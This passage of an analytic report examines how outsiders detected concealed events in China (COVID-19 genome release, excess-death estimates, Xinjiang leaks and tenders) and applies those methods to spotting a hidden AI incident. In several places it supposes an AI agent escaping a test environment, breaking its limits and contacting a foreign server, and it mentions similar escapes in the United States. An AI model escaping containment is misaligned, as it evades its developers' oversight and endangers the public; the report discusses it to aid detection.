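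Some leaks are impossible to check properly. The news agency AFP had a different list of prisoners from Xinjiang and could not verify the whole list, although Chen and Deniz (2022) found five Uyghurs abroad who recognised people on it. Protecting a source can make a leak harder to check. RUSI's *Peering into China's Decision-Making* explains that the people who released the Xinjiang Papers, a set of top-level speeches and directives, withheld the originals for the source's safety. Most readers therefore had to trust transcripts and a few reviewers who had seen more. Zenz also worried that someone might plant false documents to discredit research on Xinjiang.

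Sources face severe risks. In 2015 a Beijing court sentenced the journalist Gao Yu to seven years in prison for sending an internal Party document abroad, and an appeal court later reduced the term to five. Each leak can also make the next one less likely. In October 2019, a few months after Zenz first used internal files from local governments in Xinjiang, the authorities there ordered officials to move such data to secure or offline systems.

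### A leak from an AI developer

No internal record of a safety incident at a Chinese AI developer appears to have leaked in 2025 or 2026, not counting databases that companies accidentally exposed online. The closest case was an anonymous GitHub post in July 2025. Its author claimed to work on Huawei's Pangu models and accused colleagues of passing off other companies' models as their own. Huawei had already denied copying a rival's model. The post concerned plagiarism rather than safety, and it was mainly a personal account, which outsiders could not check the way they checked the Police Files. But it shows that someone was willing to post serious accusations about a Chinese AI laboratory.

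The number of people who know about an incident matters a great deal. If each of *n* people independently has a probability *p* of leaking it within a year, then

probability of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose *p* is one in a thousand. The chance of a leak is about 86% if 2,000 people know the secret, and about 2% if 20 do. Thousands of officials and doctors knew parts of what was happening in Hubei, but perhaps only one team and a few managers would know about an AI agent's escape from a test environment. *p* is also lower in a small group, because a company can look up who opened the incident report and quickly question all of them.

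A leak would be more likely if the incident were serious enough to report to the state. Both COVID-19 leaks came from health authorities that collected other people's data, not from hospitals. An AI company's report to the internet regulator would similarly give copies to officials who had no part in the failure and less reason to protect the company.

Leaked logs could show when the agent first broke its limits, and staff messages could show when managers found out and whether they chose to keep quiet. But most of the checks that worked for the Xinjiang leaks would be difficult to repeat, because there would be no camp to find on a satellite image and no missing relative to recognise. The size of a leak is also weaker evidence of authenticity than it was in 2022, when Zenz told DW how hard it would be to fake so many images. A language model can now write thousands of consistent log entries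 and chat messages.

If a model's weights are public, experts could test whether a leaked transcript came from it. They would run the model on the same inputs and calculate the probability it assigns to each word of the recorded output. High probabilities would suggest that the model wrote the text, but a forger could have downloaded the same model and used it to produce the transcript. If the incident involved an unreleased model, outsiders could not run the test.

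Journalists would do better to look for details that a forger could not have known. They could call the engineers named in the messages, as the BBC called police officers in Xinjiang. If the logs showed the agent contacting a server abroad, journalists could ask the server's operator whether the same connection appears in the server's records at the same second.

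## Scientists, employees and relatives abroad

A leaked file is more likely to be genuine when it comes from a friend of many years than from a stranger, and the recipient can call the friend with questions. In January 2020, the genome of the new coronavirus got out of China through such a friendship, while state laboratories that had already sequenced it had not disclosed it.

### How the genome got out

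Samples from a Wuhan patient reached Zhang Yongzhen's laboratory at the Shanghai Public Health Clinical Center at about 1:30 p.m. on 3 January. His team had the complete genome by 2 a.m. on 5 January, according to TIME's *The Chinese Scientist Who Sequenced the First COVID-19 Genome Speaks Out*. The centre warned the health authorities that the virus was probably contagious, and Zhang emailed Edward Holmes, a virologist at the University of Sydney whom he had known since 2011.

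Both men expected the government to announce the discovery and waited six days, according to Australian Doctor's *Professor Eddie Holmes*. They did not know when or whether an announcement would come. On 3 January the National Health Commission had forbidden laboratories to publish anything about the virus without permission. Some researchers at the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) also wanted to publish first and take the credit, according to people interviewed for the Associated Press' *China significantly delayed releasing coronavirus info* (2020).

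On 11 January Holmes phoned Zhang, who was on a plane about to leave Shanghai, and asked to release the genome. Zhang agreed after a minute's thought. Holmes had helped to write the scientific paper but had never had the data. He said in Sian Powell's *Sydney Uni’s Edward Holmes made the critical move as Covid hit* that he held the file for 52 minutes before it went online. He also told Australian Doctor that he had forgotten to check it, and that it "could have been DNA from a blowfly". The post on virological.org is dated 10 January, which is why some accounts give that day.

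The dates below come mainly from the Associated Press and The Japan Times (2020). The dates for Lili Ren, a virologist in Beijing, come from Firstpost.

| Date | What happened | Who abroad could see it |
|---|---|---|
| 28 December | Ren submits a sequence of the virus to GenBank, a US government database | GenBank's reviewers |
| 2–5 January | Three state laboratories finish full genomes | Nobody, officially |
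| 4 January | A Chinese colleague tells Stanley Perlman of the University of Iowa, in an encrypted chat, that four laboratories have sequenced a new coronavirus | Perlman |
| 5 January | Zhang's team finishes its genome and submits it to GenBank | Holmes hears of it; the file waits for review |
| 8 January | The Wall Street Journal reports the discovery of a new coronavirus | Everyone, but without the genome |
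| 11 January | Holmes posts the genome | Everyone |
| 12 January | The three state laboratories publish theirs | Everyone |

Ren's submission had put the sequence on an American server two weeks before the public saw it. GenBank told her that annotations were missing, she did not resubmit, and the record dropped out of the queue on 16 January. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *E&C Investigation Reveals China’s Lack of COVID-19 Transparency* presents the episode as evidence that Beijing withheld the sequence, but it is also evidence that one Chinese scientist tried to share it. Nobody abroad seems to have realised what the sequence was during those two weeks. Zhang's file was stuck in the same queue, but Holmes knew what it contained and why it mattered, and he could phone the one person able to release it.

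Supaporn Wacharapluesadee, a scientist in Bangkok, had partly sequenced a virus from a sick traveller by 9 January but had nothing to compare it with. Almost as soon as Zhang's genome appeared, she found a 100% match, which showed that the Wuhan virus had reached Thailand. The match also confirmed that the posted genome was real, because her sample came from a different patient in a different country.

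### What happened to Zhang's laboratory

On 12 January, the day after the release, the authorities ordered the laboratory to close for "rectification" without giving a specific reason, the South China Morning Post reported. Australian Doctor says the closure lasted two weeks. But *Toxic*, a 2024 Associated Press investigation, dates an order to close the laboratory to 6 January, the day after Zhang's internal warning. If that is right, the laboratory was ordered to close before he published anything. There may have been two orders.

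Zhang denied to TIME in 2020 that there had been a prolonged closure and said it was normal for officials to check his laboratory. But in an email that Holmes later gave to the Associated Press, Zhang wrote that officials "used their official power against me and our colleagues". The email deserves more weight, because a scientist who still works in China would probably play down such a dispute in public whether or not it was serious.

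Zhang later lost a post at the Chinese CDC, and the authorities barred him from working with some former partners, according to *Chinese scientist who first published COVID sequence stages protest* (Kang, 2024). In April 2024 guards kept him out of his laboratory, and he slept outside it in protest. Holmes saw this as part of a campaign against Zhang. Think Global Health reports that Zhang's agreement with the centre had expired, which may instead explain the eviction. The protest seems to have worked, as he regained access, according to Chemistry World's *Chinese scientist who published Sars-CoV-2 genome without approval regains access to lab*.

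### What the heads of the two agencies told each other

George Gao, head of the Chinese CDC, and Robert Redfield, head of the American one, were also on good terms and spoke several times in early January. Redfield told congressional staff about the calls (House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, *Interview of Robert Redfield, M.D*, 2022). Gao first told him of 27 cases, all from the market, with no evidence of spread between people. Two or three days later, Redfield noticed clusters of relatives among the patients and asked how China defined a case. China was counting only patients with unexplained pneumonia who came from the market, so every case was bound to have a link to it. Redfield suggested looking elsewhere. Some time between 6 and 10 January, Gao called back and said there were hundreds of cases that had nothing to do with the market. Wuhan's public count on 7 January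 was 59 cases.

That was important news, and Redfield called Gao "very forthcoming". But it was a spoken summary that nobody else could check, and neither man warned the public. Every laboratory in the world could use Holmes's post, and Redfield's agency used it to develop a test within seven to ten days.

The Japan Times reports that on 8 January Gao also admitted that the virus was passing between people. Redfield testified that he had no evidence of this at the time, only his instincts about the clusters. The newspaper's sources were two people who knew Redfield's version of the call, so both accounts depend on his memory.

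Formal requests produced even less. Redfield wrote to Gao on 6 January offering American experts, but never received an invitation. American Oversight later obtained the letter. In a cable the next day, released in Judicial Watch's *PRC Response to Pneumonia Cases Shows Increased Transparency Over Past Outbreaks* (2022), the US embassy praised Wuhan's regular announcements but complained that basic data were missing, such as when each patient fell ill. Some of the embassy's contacts said they had instructions not to discuss the outbreak. Gauden Galea, the WHO's representative in China, said in a recorded internal meeting that Beijing was giving the agency information 15 minutes before it appeared on state television.

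Close official ties seem to restrain what scientists say in public much more than what they say in private. Gao said far more on the phone than he did in public. The WHO's staff praised China in public partly to coax out more data, and they worried about losing access and getting Chinese scientists into trouble. Zhang, however, published despite his official ties, which included a post at the Chinese CDC. Private statements are little help to outsiders unless the person who hears them is willing to speak.

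Official ties can also place a foreigner inside the relevant Chinese agency. An American doctor worked at the Chinese CDC until July 2019, when the US government withdrew the post. Jeffrey Koplan, a former head of the US CDC, thought someone in that position could learn a great deal about a new disease. A White House spokesman replied that even 100 people would have made no difference. He is probably right about December, because Wuhan's hospitals had not reported their cases to the Chinese CDC and Gao himself learned of them from the internet. But the agency had sequenced the virus by 3 January, and a doctor working there might well have heard about it from colleagues.

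### Relatives as witnesses

Relatives abroad often have much less evidence than Zhang, who could send a data file. They may know only that a brother in Xinjiang has stopped answering the phone. The Xinjiang Victims Database gathers such reports and official documents to record by name the people whom the authorities there have detained, mainly since 2017, according to ACLED's *Xinjiang Victims Database*.

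Some of the fullest entries are for ethnic Kazakhs. *China hounds Xinjiang data collectors* reports that more than 2,400 of them have profiles, many with video testimony from several relatives in Kazakhstan. Other entries come from leaked government lists and may record only that a person was "in custody" in 2018. Coverage therefore depends heavily on who has relatives abroad and which counties' files leaked.

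The Xinjiang Victims Database publishes a list of its sources and marks some as anonymous, pseudonymous or "unverified". In the second quarter of 2024 it added 3,280 people, rated 922 of the new entries as high-quality and counted 920 (28%) as independently corroborated (Xinjiang Victims Database, 2024). In the first quarter of 2026 it added 788 people and counted only 10 as corroborated (Xinjiang Victims Database, 2026). The newer entries may be just as accurate. If most came from internal government lists, many of the people on them would have no relative abroad who could vouch for them. The project also runs statistical tests to check whether documents are authentic. In early 2026 it tested a village welfare record that marked 14 of more than 100 applicants as in detention.

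Public testimony is also far from complete. Of the 55 former detainees interviewed for Amnesty International's *Research Methods*, 44 had never told any part of their story in public. The share among all former detainees could be lower, because Amnesty may have looked for people who had not spoken before.

### What silence from home can show

Suppose a detained person has a 95% chance of being out of contact for a month. In a family that normally talks every week, perhaps 5% of relatives who are free would go quiet for that long. A month of silence would then be 19 times as likely if the relative were detained as if they were free (a likelihood ratio of 0.95 ÷ 0.05), so it would be strong evidence that something is wrong.

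Many Uyghur families do not talk normally. The Uyghur Human Rights Project's *Fading Ties* cites reports that Uyghurs abroad are afraid to contact relatives because the state might retaliate against them. If half of the relatives who are free also go quiet, the ratio falls to 0.95 ÷ 0.5, or about 2. It would be stronger evidence if one person went silent while the rest of the family still answered but avoided mentioning him. Even that would not show where he is, what the charge was or whether he is alive.

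Witnesses abroad fall silent too. Amnesty International removed 37 of the 126 stories in *Like we were enemies in a war* because it could no longer reach the relatives for updates. One of the remaining stories is about Abdurahman Memet, a tour guide whom police took away in July 2019. His nephew believes they took him because he had leaked letters from the camps. A relative abroad had received the letters, which then spread online and in the Xinjiang Victims Database. The World (2022) describes a woman abroad who recognised 56 people on a leaked list of prisoners and feared for her family in China if she spoke.

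Anyone who publishes testimony should assume that the authorities will read it. In the first quarter of 2026, the database logged 3,625 views of victims' entries from addresses in mainland China, and it presumes that these views came from the government or the police.

### Whom would an AI engineer tell?

Chinese and foreign AI researchers know each other. WIRED found that about 3% of papers at the 2025 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had authors at both American and Chinese institutions. In July 2025 the International Dialogues on AI Safety brought together senior scientists from China and the West in Shanghai, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. Two Beijing universities, a Chinese security laboratory and the Chinese campus of the University of Nottingham jointly ran one of the deception experiments that Baptista and Chen describe.

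Most of these people are academics, though, and an incident would happen inside a company. A professor who attends safety dialogues may hear about an escaped agent only as gossip, if at all. In 2025, Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of the Hoover Institution studied the researchers behind DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work, while about a quarter had spent time at an American institution. Some of that quarter presumably still have a former supervisor or flatmate they could message, as Perlman's colleague did.

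Travel limits are making such friendships harder to form. In early 2025 Chinese officials warned leading AI researchers and executives not to visit the United States, fearing they might reveal technical information or that Washington might detain them as leverage. GZERO Media's *China warns AI executives over US travel* notes that this was advice and not a formal ban. DeepSeek staff began handing in their passports around the same time, according to The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*. In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that founders, researchers and executives at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek now needed official approval to travel abroad if the state considered their work strategically important. Heise online's *China expands travel restrictions for AI talent* notes that it was unclear how many people this covered. Investment rules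 in force since 1 July also restrict sending technical staff abroad, according to the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*.

Officials who wanted to protect trade secrets would impose these limits anyway, so the limits are almost no evidence that China is hiding an incident. They will probably hinder detection more as time passes. Zhang and Holmes had been friends for almost nine years before their key phone call. An encrypted app can keep an old friendship like theirs going without travel, but an engineer who joins DeepSeek in 2027 may never get the chance to start one with someone abroad.

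### Whistleblowers and regulators

Employees could also go public. In June 2024, 13 current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for the right to warn the public about risks from AI. Chinese companies have not faced the same calls from employees or, Baptista and Chen add, from senior executives who want a slower race. But a Chinese engineer who had seen something alarming would have good reason to keep quiet, so outsiders should expect few public warnings however many incidents there have been. Calls for caution are also much more common than disclosures of a particular accident, even in the United States.

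Official contacts on AI have so far given outsiders a general picture without the awkward part, roughly as Gao's first call did. In July 2026, officials from the Cyberspace Administration of China told a foreign diplomat that Moonshot's Kimi-K3 was three to six months behind its best American rivals. The diplomat passed this on to Reuters anonymously. Regulators evidently do discuss sensitive subjects with foreigners, but this was an estimate of capability and not very embarrassing to share. In September, Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, suggested that Chinese developers might need to advance further before they met escapes like the American ones. If the regulators' estimate was right, that explanation will not hold for long.

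If an engineer did tell a friend abroad about an AI incident, the account would be harder to check than Zhang's. Several laboratories had samples of the virus, and Supaporn could compare the genome he had sequenced with a sample from a patient in Bangkok, but usually only the developer has the logs of an AI incident. The friend might be able to reproduce the failure by giving a similar model the same tools and instructions, but that would show only that the incident could have happened. To persuade anyone else, the friend would need the logs or the engineer's name.

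Either could identify the source. In a small team, the details alone might be enough, so a foreign researcher who repeated them could expose a friend without naming anyone.

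## Deaths, hospital use and purchases

An analyst abroad can count obituaries without endangering a contact in China. Chinese universities publish them to honour the dead, and procurement rules require public bodies to publish purchase notices. Analysts have used such records to measure known events and to look for unannounced ones. Finding an unannounced event is much harder, because the analyst doesn't know the place, the date or what kind of trace to expect.

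### Counting the dead after zero-COVID

The best-studied case of measurement is the wave of COVID-19 that followed the end of China's zero-COVID controls on 7 December 2022. Surveillance by the Chinese CDC suggested that about 90% of the population caught the virus within weeks, far more than the 248 million in the leaked minutes. Nobody doubted that the wave had happened, but the number of deaths was disputed. Officials reported roughly 60,000 deaths in health facilities by 12 January 2023 and 81,000 in hospitals by 30 January. Both figures exclude people who died at home.

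Researchers therefore tried to estimate *excess deaths*, the number above what earlier years would lead one to expect:

excess deaths = actual deaths − expected deaths

In most rich countries the actual number comes from death registers. China did not publish national registers for those months, so researchers had to estimate both terms, and they used very different methods.

| Evidence | Who is counted | Estimated deaths | 95% interval |
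|---|---|---|---|
| Obituaries from three universities and Baidu searches | Aged 30 and over | 1.87 million | 0.71–4.43 million |
| Obituaries of Chinese Academy of Engineering members | Urban residents | 917,000 | 425,000–1.45 million |
| Household survey | Aged 60 and over | 1.35 million | None given |
| Infection model | All ages, COVID-19 deaths only | 1.41 million | 1.14–1.73 million |

*Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the highest of these figures. It uses obituaries from two universities in Beijing and one in Harbin, which together had about 47,000 current and retired staff. At the Beijing universities, 130 of them died in December 2022, about five times the expected number. At the Harbin university, 12 died in December and 19 in January, compared with a normal three a month.

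To get from three campuses to a country, the researchers used the search engine Baidu, which publishes an index of how often people look up a term. Searches for words such as "crematorium" and "funeral parlour" had risen in step with the campus deaths. They assumed that the relationship held everywhere:

rise in deaths in a province = rise in searches there × (rise in deaths ÷ rise in searches) in the reference region

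For instance, if searches had doubled in Beijing while deaths tripled, a 60% rise in searches in another province would imply a 120% rise in deaths there. Multiplying each province's implied rise by its expected deaths and adding the results gave the total.

People who haven't lost anybody may also search for crematoria out of fear, for example after reading about queues at one, which weakens the evidence from searches. Xiao and colleagues found no similar rise in some unrelated search terms, but this does little to rule out fear as a cause, since fear of a deadly epidemic would raise searches about death in particular. Edward Goldstein of Harvard Medical School objected in a comment on the paper that outbreaks on campuses can be far more explosive than in the general population. Xiao and colleagues noted that university staff are older than average, which could make the estimate too high,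 and better off, which could make it too low.

### Academicians, families and a simulated million

Raphson and Lipsitch's *Estimated excess deaths due to COVID-19 among the urban population* uses obituaries from a smaller and more elite group, the members of the Chinese Academy of Engineering. For each age group over 80, the researchers subtracted the usual winter death rate from the rate in December 2022 and January 2023. The difference was about 4 deaths per 100 people among members aged 85 to 89, and 0.94 among those aged 80 to 84, with an interval from −0.54 to 3.16. Because this interval includes zero, the data don't establish that deaths rose in the younger group. The researchers then extrapolated from these rates to the whole urban population, using data from Hong Kong for younger people.

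Academicians are an unrepresentative sample of urban China. Before the pandemic, their death rates were a twelfth to a quarter of the national rates for men of the same age. The epidemiologist John Ioannidis also noted that the Chinese Academy of Sciences had nearly as many members as the Academy of Engineering but only 12 deaths in the same two months, compared with 28. Using the Academy of Sciences' deaths instead might have roughly halved the estimate.

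Ioannidis tested the general approach on elites in countries with good registers. Deaths among fellows of the British Academy rose by 34% during the pandemic years, while deaths in the UK were only 6% above normal. American Nobel laureates died less often than before, although deaths in the United States were 14% above normal. Elite deaths were a poor guide to national deaths in both cases, but the elite samples were so small that the results are also compatible with no change. The test is also slightly unfair to the method's use in China, because the British and American deaths were spread over three years, whereas China's came in a spike of a few weeks, which is much easier to see in a small group.

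Prabhat Jha led a household survey that was not limited to elites. In April 2023 his team asked 8,004 adults in an online panel whether anyone in their immediate family had died since early 2020, and when. The answers covered 35,708 people. Most of the questions were about spending and travel, which reduced the risk that bereaved people would be more willing than others to take part. Among relatives aged 60 and over, the survey found about 50 deaths in December and January, roughly double the expected 24.

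The rest is arithmetic. The United Nations estimates that about 8.1 million Chinese people aged 60 and over died in 2019, or 675,000 a month. If that number doubled for two months, the extra deaths were

675,000 × 2 months = 1.35 million

The whole result therefore depends on those 50 deaths. Chance could easily have produced as few as 37 or as many as 66, which would put the excess anywhere from about 0.7 to 2.4 million, even if the expected 24 were exactly right. Only about 4% of the people invited completed the survey. The baseline also ignores the normal rise in deaths in winter, which may explain part of the doubling in January.

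In *Estimate of COVID-19 Deaths, China, December 2022–February 2023*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2023) estimated deaths by simulating a million people with China's mix of ages and vaccinations. They infected these people at the rate the Chinese CDC had found by testing 420,000 people, and gave each infected person a probability of dying based on age and vaccination. About 1,000 of the million died, equivalent to 1.41 million deaths across China, or about 17 times the official count. When they assumed that overloaded hospitals had made the virus deadlier on the three worst days, the total rose to 2.11 million.

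This estimate's interval is the narrowest in the table and the most misleading. It comes from running the simulation 1,000 times, so it mostly reflects random variation within the model, not the possibility that the inputs were wrong. Different inputs can change the estimate greatly. Ioannidis and colleagues used death rates from Hong Kong and South Korea with their own assumptions, and projected 249,000 and 153,000 deaths in their main scenario. The simulation also relies on infection data from the Chinese government, so it is not a fully independent check on the government's figures.

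### How far the estimates agree

The systematic review *Excess mortality in Mainland China* (Fung, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found seven peer-reviewed studies of excess deaths in the wave. The four national estimates ranged from 0.71 to 1.87 million. The review counted Raphson and Lipsitch's urban figure as national and left out Du's because it counts only COVID-19 deaths. All the studies that used indirect methods scored below six on a ten-point scale for risk of bias.

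The two studies with full marks used real death registers, but only for an unnamed town and an unnamed district of Shanghai. The district registered 20,990 deaths in eleven weeks, when about 7,650 would have been normal. Deaths in the town were about two and a half times the expected number. Shanghai is not typical of China, but these counts make a nationwide doubling of deaths easier to believe.

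Fung and colleagues stress that the choice of reference period can change the estimate of excess deaths. The baseline for the Shanghai district came almost entirely from the zero-COVID years, when fewer people than usual were dying. In *Inferring China's excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Huang, Li and Yin estimate the national shortfall at 1.48 million deaths over 35 months, or about 6%. Raising the district's baseline by 6% would lower its excess from 174% to about 160%, so the choice of period has a fairly small effect in this case.

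Huang, Li and Yin also produced the lowest national estimate, 713,000, from searches about mourning and funerals. Fung and colleagues attribute the low figure to a high baseline of 2.2 million expected deaths, but that baseline covers three months and the others cover two. Per month, it is about 730,000, compared with 650,000 for Xiao and colleagues. This difference can explain only a small part of the gap between 713,000 and 1.87 million. Most of the gap must come from how each team estimated deaths from search data.

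A newer study by He, Li and Quan (2025) partly answers the complaint about choosing one academy. According to Stanford SCCEI's *Elite Death Notices Expose the Hidden Toll of China’s Zero-COVID Exit*, they followed 10,705 prominent people over 65, including members of both academies, delegates to the national legislature and senior Party leaders. They assumed that ordinary people were at least as likely to die as elites of the same age and sex, and estimated a lower bound of 1.44 million deaths and an exploratory upper bound of 2.56 million. The lower bound depends on that assumption, which their own data give some reason to doubt. Deaths rose most among the highest-ranking elites, who were older and may have been frailer because excellent care had kept them alive with serious illnesses.

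China's own National Bureau of Statistics also reported a rise in deaths from all causes, from an average of 10 million a year between 2018 and 2020 to 10.4 million in 2022 and 11.1 million in 2023. That is 1.5 million more deaths over the two years than at the earlier average, although an ageing population would account for some of the increase.

The wave probably killed around a million people or more, at least ten times the hospital count. Much of the gap may come from definitions, as with the two Hubei counts from February 2020. Du and colleagues also list reporting delays and deliberate reclassification as possible causes. The estimates show how many deaths are missing from the official count, but not why they are missing or who left them out.

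Obituaries were also fast. Chen's *Top engineers and scientists dying at unprecedented rate* reported that the Academy of Engineering had announced 20 deaths between 15 December and 4 January, compared with an average of 16 a year, or about one every three weeks. If nobody had known about the wave, the list would have been a strong warning, though it would not have identified the disease. It is a better signal than most other Chinese records because the academy's membership is fixed, its deaths are normally few and steady, and it announces them whether or not anything is wrong.

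### Cars outside Wuhan's hospitals

In June 2020 a group of researchers in Boston tried to use public traces for discovery. They wanted to know whether the virus had been spreading in Wuhan before the first recorded cases of December 2019. Nsoesie, Rader and colleagues (2020), in *Analysis of hospital traffic and search engine data in Wuhan China*, took 111 satellite images from January 2018 to April 2020 and obtained 140 counts of the cars parked at six hospitals. They divided each count by that hospital's average for the same part of the week, so that a busy Monday would not look like an epidemic:

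relative count = cars in the image ÷ average for that hospital on weekdays, Saturdays or Sundays

A smoothed curve through the results climbed steeply from August 2019 and peaked in December. Five of the six hospitals had their busiest day in September or October. Baidu searches from Wuhan for "diarrhea" also began to rise in August, and searches for "cough" rose later.

The idea was reasonable, because members of the same group had already shown that the number of cars at hospitals in Latin America tracked respiratory illness, and that Baidu searches tracked influenza in China. The researchers wrote in the study that they could not confirm that the new virus had caused the increase, but this caveat was not widely repeated. President Trump tweeted a news item about the study, and a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman called its conclusion "incredibly ridiculous", as DW reported.

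BBC's *Coronavirus* (2020) found that the angle of an image could change the number of cars counted at a hospital. In an image of one hospital from October 2018, tall buildings hide part of the car park. An image from October 2019, taken at a different angle, shows the same spaces in full, so the count would have gone up even if the number of cars had not. Another hospital had an underground car park. Benjamin Rader, one of the study's lead researchers, agreed that they could not account for underground parking and called it a limitation of this kind of research.

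The statistics were even weaker. In *Comment on “Analysis of hospital traffic and search engine data”*, Chen, Du and colleagues counted the data points in the published chart and found between 7 and 37 per hospital over more than two years. One of the six was a maternity and children's hospital, where adults with pneumonia would be unlikely to go.

They mainly criticized the smoothing. For each date, the method fits a line to the nearest points, and the analyst chooses what share of all the points to include. Nsoesie and colleagues had used 40%. With 30%, Chen and colleagues got two extra peaks, at the end of 2018 and in mid-2019, which made the late 2019 peak stand out much less. With 80%, the late 2019 peak disappeared. The original curve also starts to fall in early December, although traffic actually collapsed on 23 January, when Wuhan locked down. Because the method places that drop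 seven weeks too early, it cannot reliably date the start of an outbreak to August.

The search data had a different flaw. The Chinese phrase used for "diarrhea" meant "symptom of diarrhoea", which few people type. The BBC found that searches for the ordinary word fell between August and the outbreak. Rader replied that they had chosen the phrase because it best matched confirmed cases of COVID-19. But Chen and colleagues found that searches for this phrase had risen across China, and more visibly than in Wuhan, so the rise in Wuhan was not evidence of an outbreak there. A scientist quoted by the Science Media Centre made the same complaint about the whole design, which looked only at the city already known to be the centre of the outbreak and had no comparison cities outside Hubei.

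Scale is also a problem, because an outbreak large enough to fill hospital car parks in September would have put many people in intensive care by October. Wuhan's doctors would very likely have noticed an unfamiliar pneumonia before late December.

Chen and colleagues preferred a study of WeChat posts, in which the word "SARS" spiked in the first three days of December, when the first confirmed patient fell ill. The same doubt applies to this study, because one sick person, whose doctors did not yet know what was wrong, could hardly have made a whole country talk about SARS. The spike may be chance. If an analyst checks ten search terms in each of 20 cities, and each series has a 5% chance of an impressive rise in any given autumn, about ten of the 200 series will show one even if nothing has happened.

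### PCR machines and an air incinerator

The next attempt, published in October 2021 by the Australian-American cybersecurity company Internet 2.0, analysed contracts for PCR equipment, which laboratories use to copy and identify genetic material. *China PCR Purchases Spiked in Months Before First Known Covid Cases* (Tarabay, 2021) reports that the company found 1,716 contracts from 2007 to 2019 on a commercial site that copies Chinese government tenders. Spending in Hubei rose from 36.7 million yuan in 2018 to 67.36 million in 2019, with most of the increase in the second half of 2019. The main buyers also changed, from farm researchers and hospitals to disease control centres.

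The company concluded with "high confidence" that the pandemic had begun much earlier than China told the WHO. It singled out purchases by a military hospital in May, a district disease control centre in September and the Wuhan Institute of Virology in November.

Several specialists were unimpressed by the purchasing data. Amesh Adalja of Johns Hopkins University said that laboratories everywhere had been buying more PCR equipment before the pandemic, and that the data added nothing "plus or minus". Laboratories also use PCR equipment to test animals, and China was fighting an epidemic of African swine fever in 2019. An Australian biochemist who asked not to be named saw signs of a sudden need for testing, but said the contracts didn't show what the buyers were testing for.

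David Robinson, who led the research, replied that the timing of the contracts and the identity of the buyers supported the idea of a new human disease, but that the findings were not conclusive proof. He and his co-chief executive also said that the data did "not support any origins conclusions" and did not identify when the pandemic began. That statement is hard to reconcile with high confidence that the pandemic began much earlier.

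These purchases may not have been a response to COVID-19. According to The Record's *New PCR test intelligence around Wuhan*, the number of contracts in Hubei was already growing, from 52 in 2015 to 135 in 2019, an average of 27% a year. The 84% jump in spending is well above that trend, but a few large orders can shift a total of this size. The September purchases were for the Military World Games, which brought more than 9,000 athletes to Wuhan the following month. The May purchase came about five months before the earliest plausible date for the first human case, as estimated in a 2021 study in *Science*.

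Unlike Nsoesie and colleagues, Internet 2.0 compared Hubei with other regions. Spending was fairly flat in most of them, but it also rose sharply in Beijing, where nobody has suggested there was an outbreak in 2019. Suppose that in an ordinary year two regions in 20 see a jump like Hubei's. Even if a hidden outbreak were certain to cause one, the likelihood ratio would be only 1 ÷ 0.1, or 10. An observer who started with odds of 1 to 1,000 that an outbreak had begun by the summer would end with odds of 1 to 100.

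Individual tenders are even easier to overinterpret. ProPublica and *Vanity Fair* jointly reported that Republican staff in the US Senate had used procurement notices, among other clues, to argue that the pandemic began with an accident at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. On 19 November 2019, the institute invited bids for a costly air incinerator, and a senior safety official arrived the same day to discuss a "complex and grave situation". One expert thought such a device could be a quick fix for a problem with air filters, according to the Asia Times version of the story.

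But a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses buys safety equipment routinely, and a buyer has to settle the specifications and budget before it can publish a tender, so the shared date is suggestive at most. ProPublica later added an editor's note to its story, and several researchers told the New York Times that the Senate report was a step backward (Zimmer and Mueller, 2022). Bush School's *Muddy Waters* (2024) corrected a simple mistake by changing the value of one Wuhan contract from $55.1 million to $550,000.

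### Why tenders exposed the camps in Xinjiang

Procurement records also helped outside researchers document the Xinjiang camps. In 2018, while Beijing still denied that the camps existed, Adrian Zenz collected 73 construction and procurement bids worth about 680 million yuan, which he analysed in the Jamestown Foundation's *Evidence for China’s Political Re-Education Campaign in Xinjiang*. One county had ordered a surrounding wall and a monitoring system for a "transformation through education" centre, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *List of Government Bids Related to Re-Education Facilities*. Another bid was for a 22,000-square-metre "school" with dormitories, classrooms and a guard room. The Lowy Institute's *Xinjiang’s transformation through education camps* notes that some of the facilities exceeded 10,000 square metres.

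That October, the news agency AFP used more than 1,500 public documents to count at least 181 camps, according to The China Project's *Cuffs, cattle prods, and Chinese textbooks in Xinjiang*. One department in Hotan prefecture that ran such centres had ordered 550 electric cattle prods, 1,367 pairs of handcuffs, and more than 2,700 each of police batons and cans of pepper spray (Hong Kong Free Press' *Tear gas, Tasers, textbooks* (2018)).

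These purchases have a very high likelihood ratio because almost no real school needs 550 cattle prods, whereas any hospital might buy a PCR machine. The notices also described the hidden facilities, including their walls and guard rooms, while the Wuhan contracts showed only that somebody wanted to test for something. The notices often gave a location too, so other researchers could look for the buildings in satellite images. Researchers matched one site in Shule county to a tender for a "legal education conversion school", and the images seem to show a dozen large buildings and six detention wings there.

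Witnesses had been describing the camps for about a year when Zenz searched, so he also knew the region, the period and the official vocabulary. The tenders let him estimate the size and cost of camps known from scattered testimony. His work was partly discovery and partly measurement, which is probably the most that outsiders should expect from purchase records.

### What an AI incident would change

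No published work seems to have tested which purchases follow an AI incident, in China or anywhere else. The possibilities below are inferred from what the people involved would need.

| Record | How an incident might change it | Ordinary reasons for the same change |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency security contracts | A victim hires specialists to find an agent and remove it | Ransomware, a failed audit, new regulations |
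| Orders for servers | The owner no longer trusts machines that the agent reached | Growth, routine upgrades |
| Rented computing power | A developer isolates part of its own network and rents capacity elsewhere | A new model, a shortage of chips |
| Contracts for AI products | Customers cancel and look for another supplier | Price, poor performance, an expired contract |
| Deaths and hospital visits | A faulty system disrupts care or gives dangerous advice | Influenza, heat, a change in how hospitals count |

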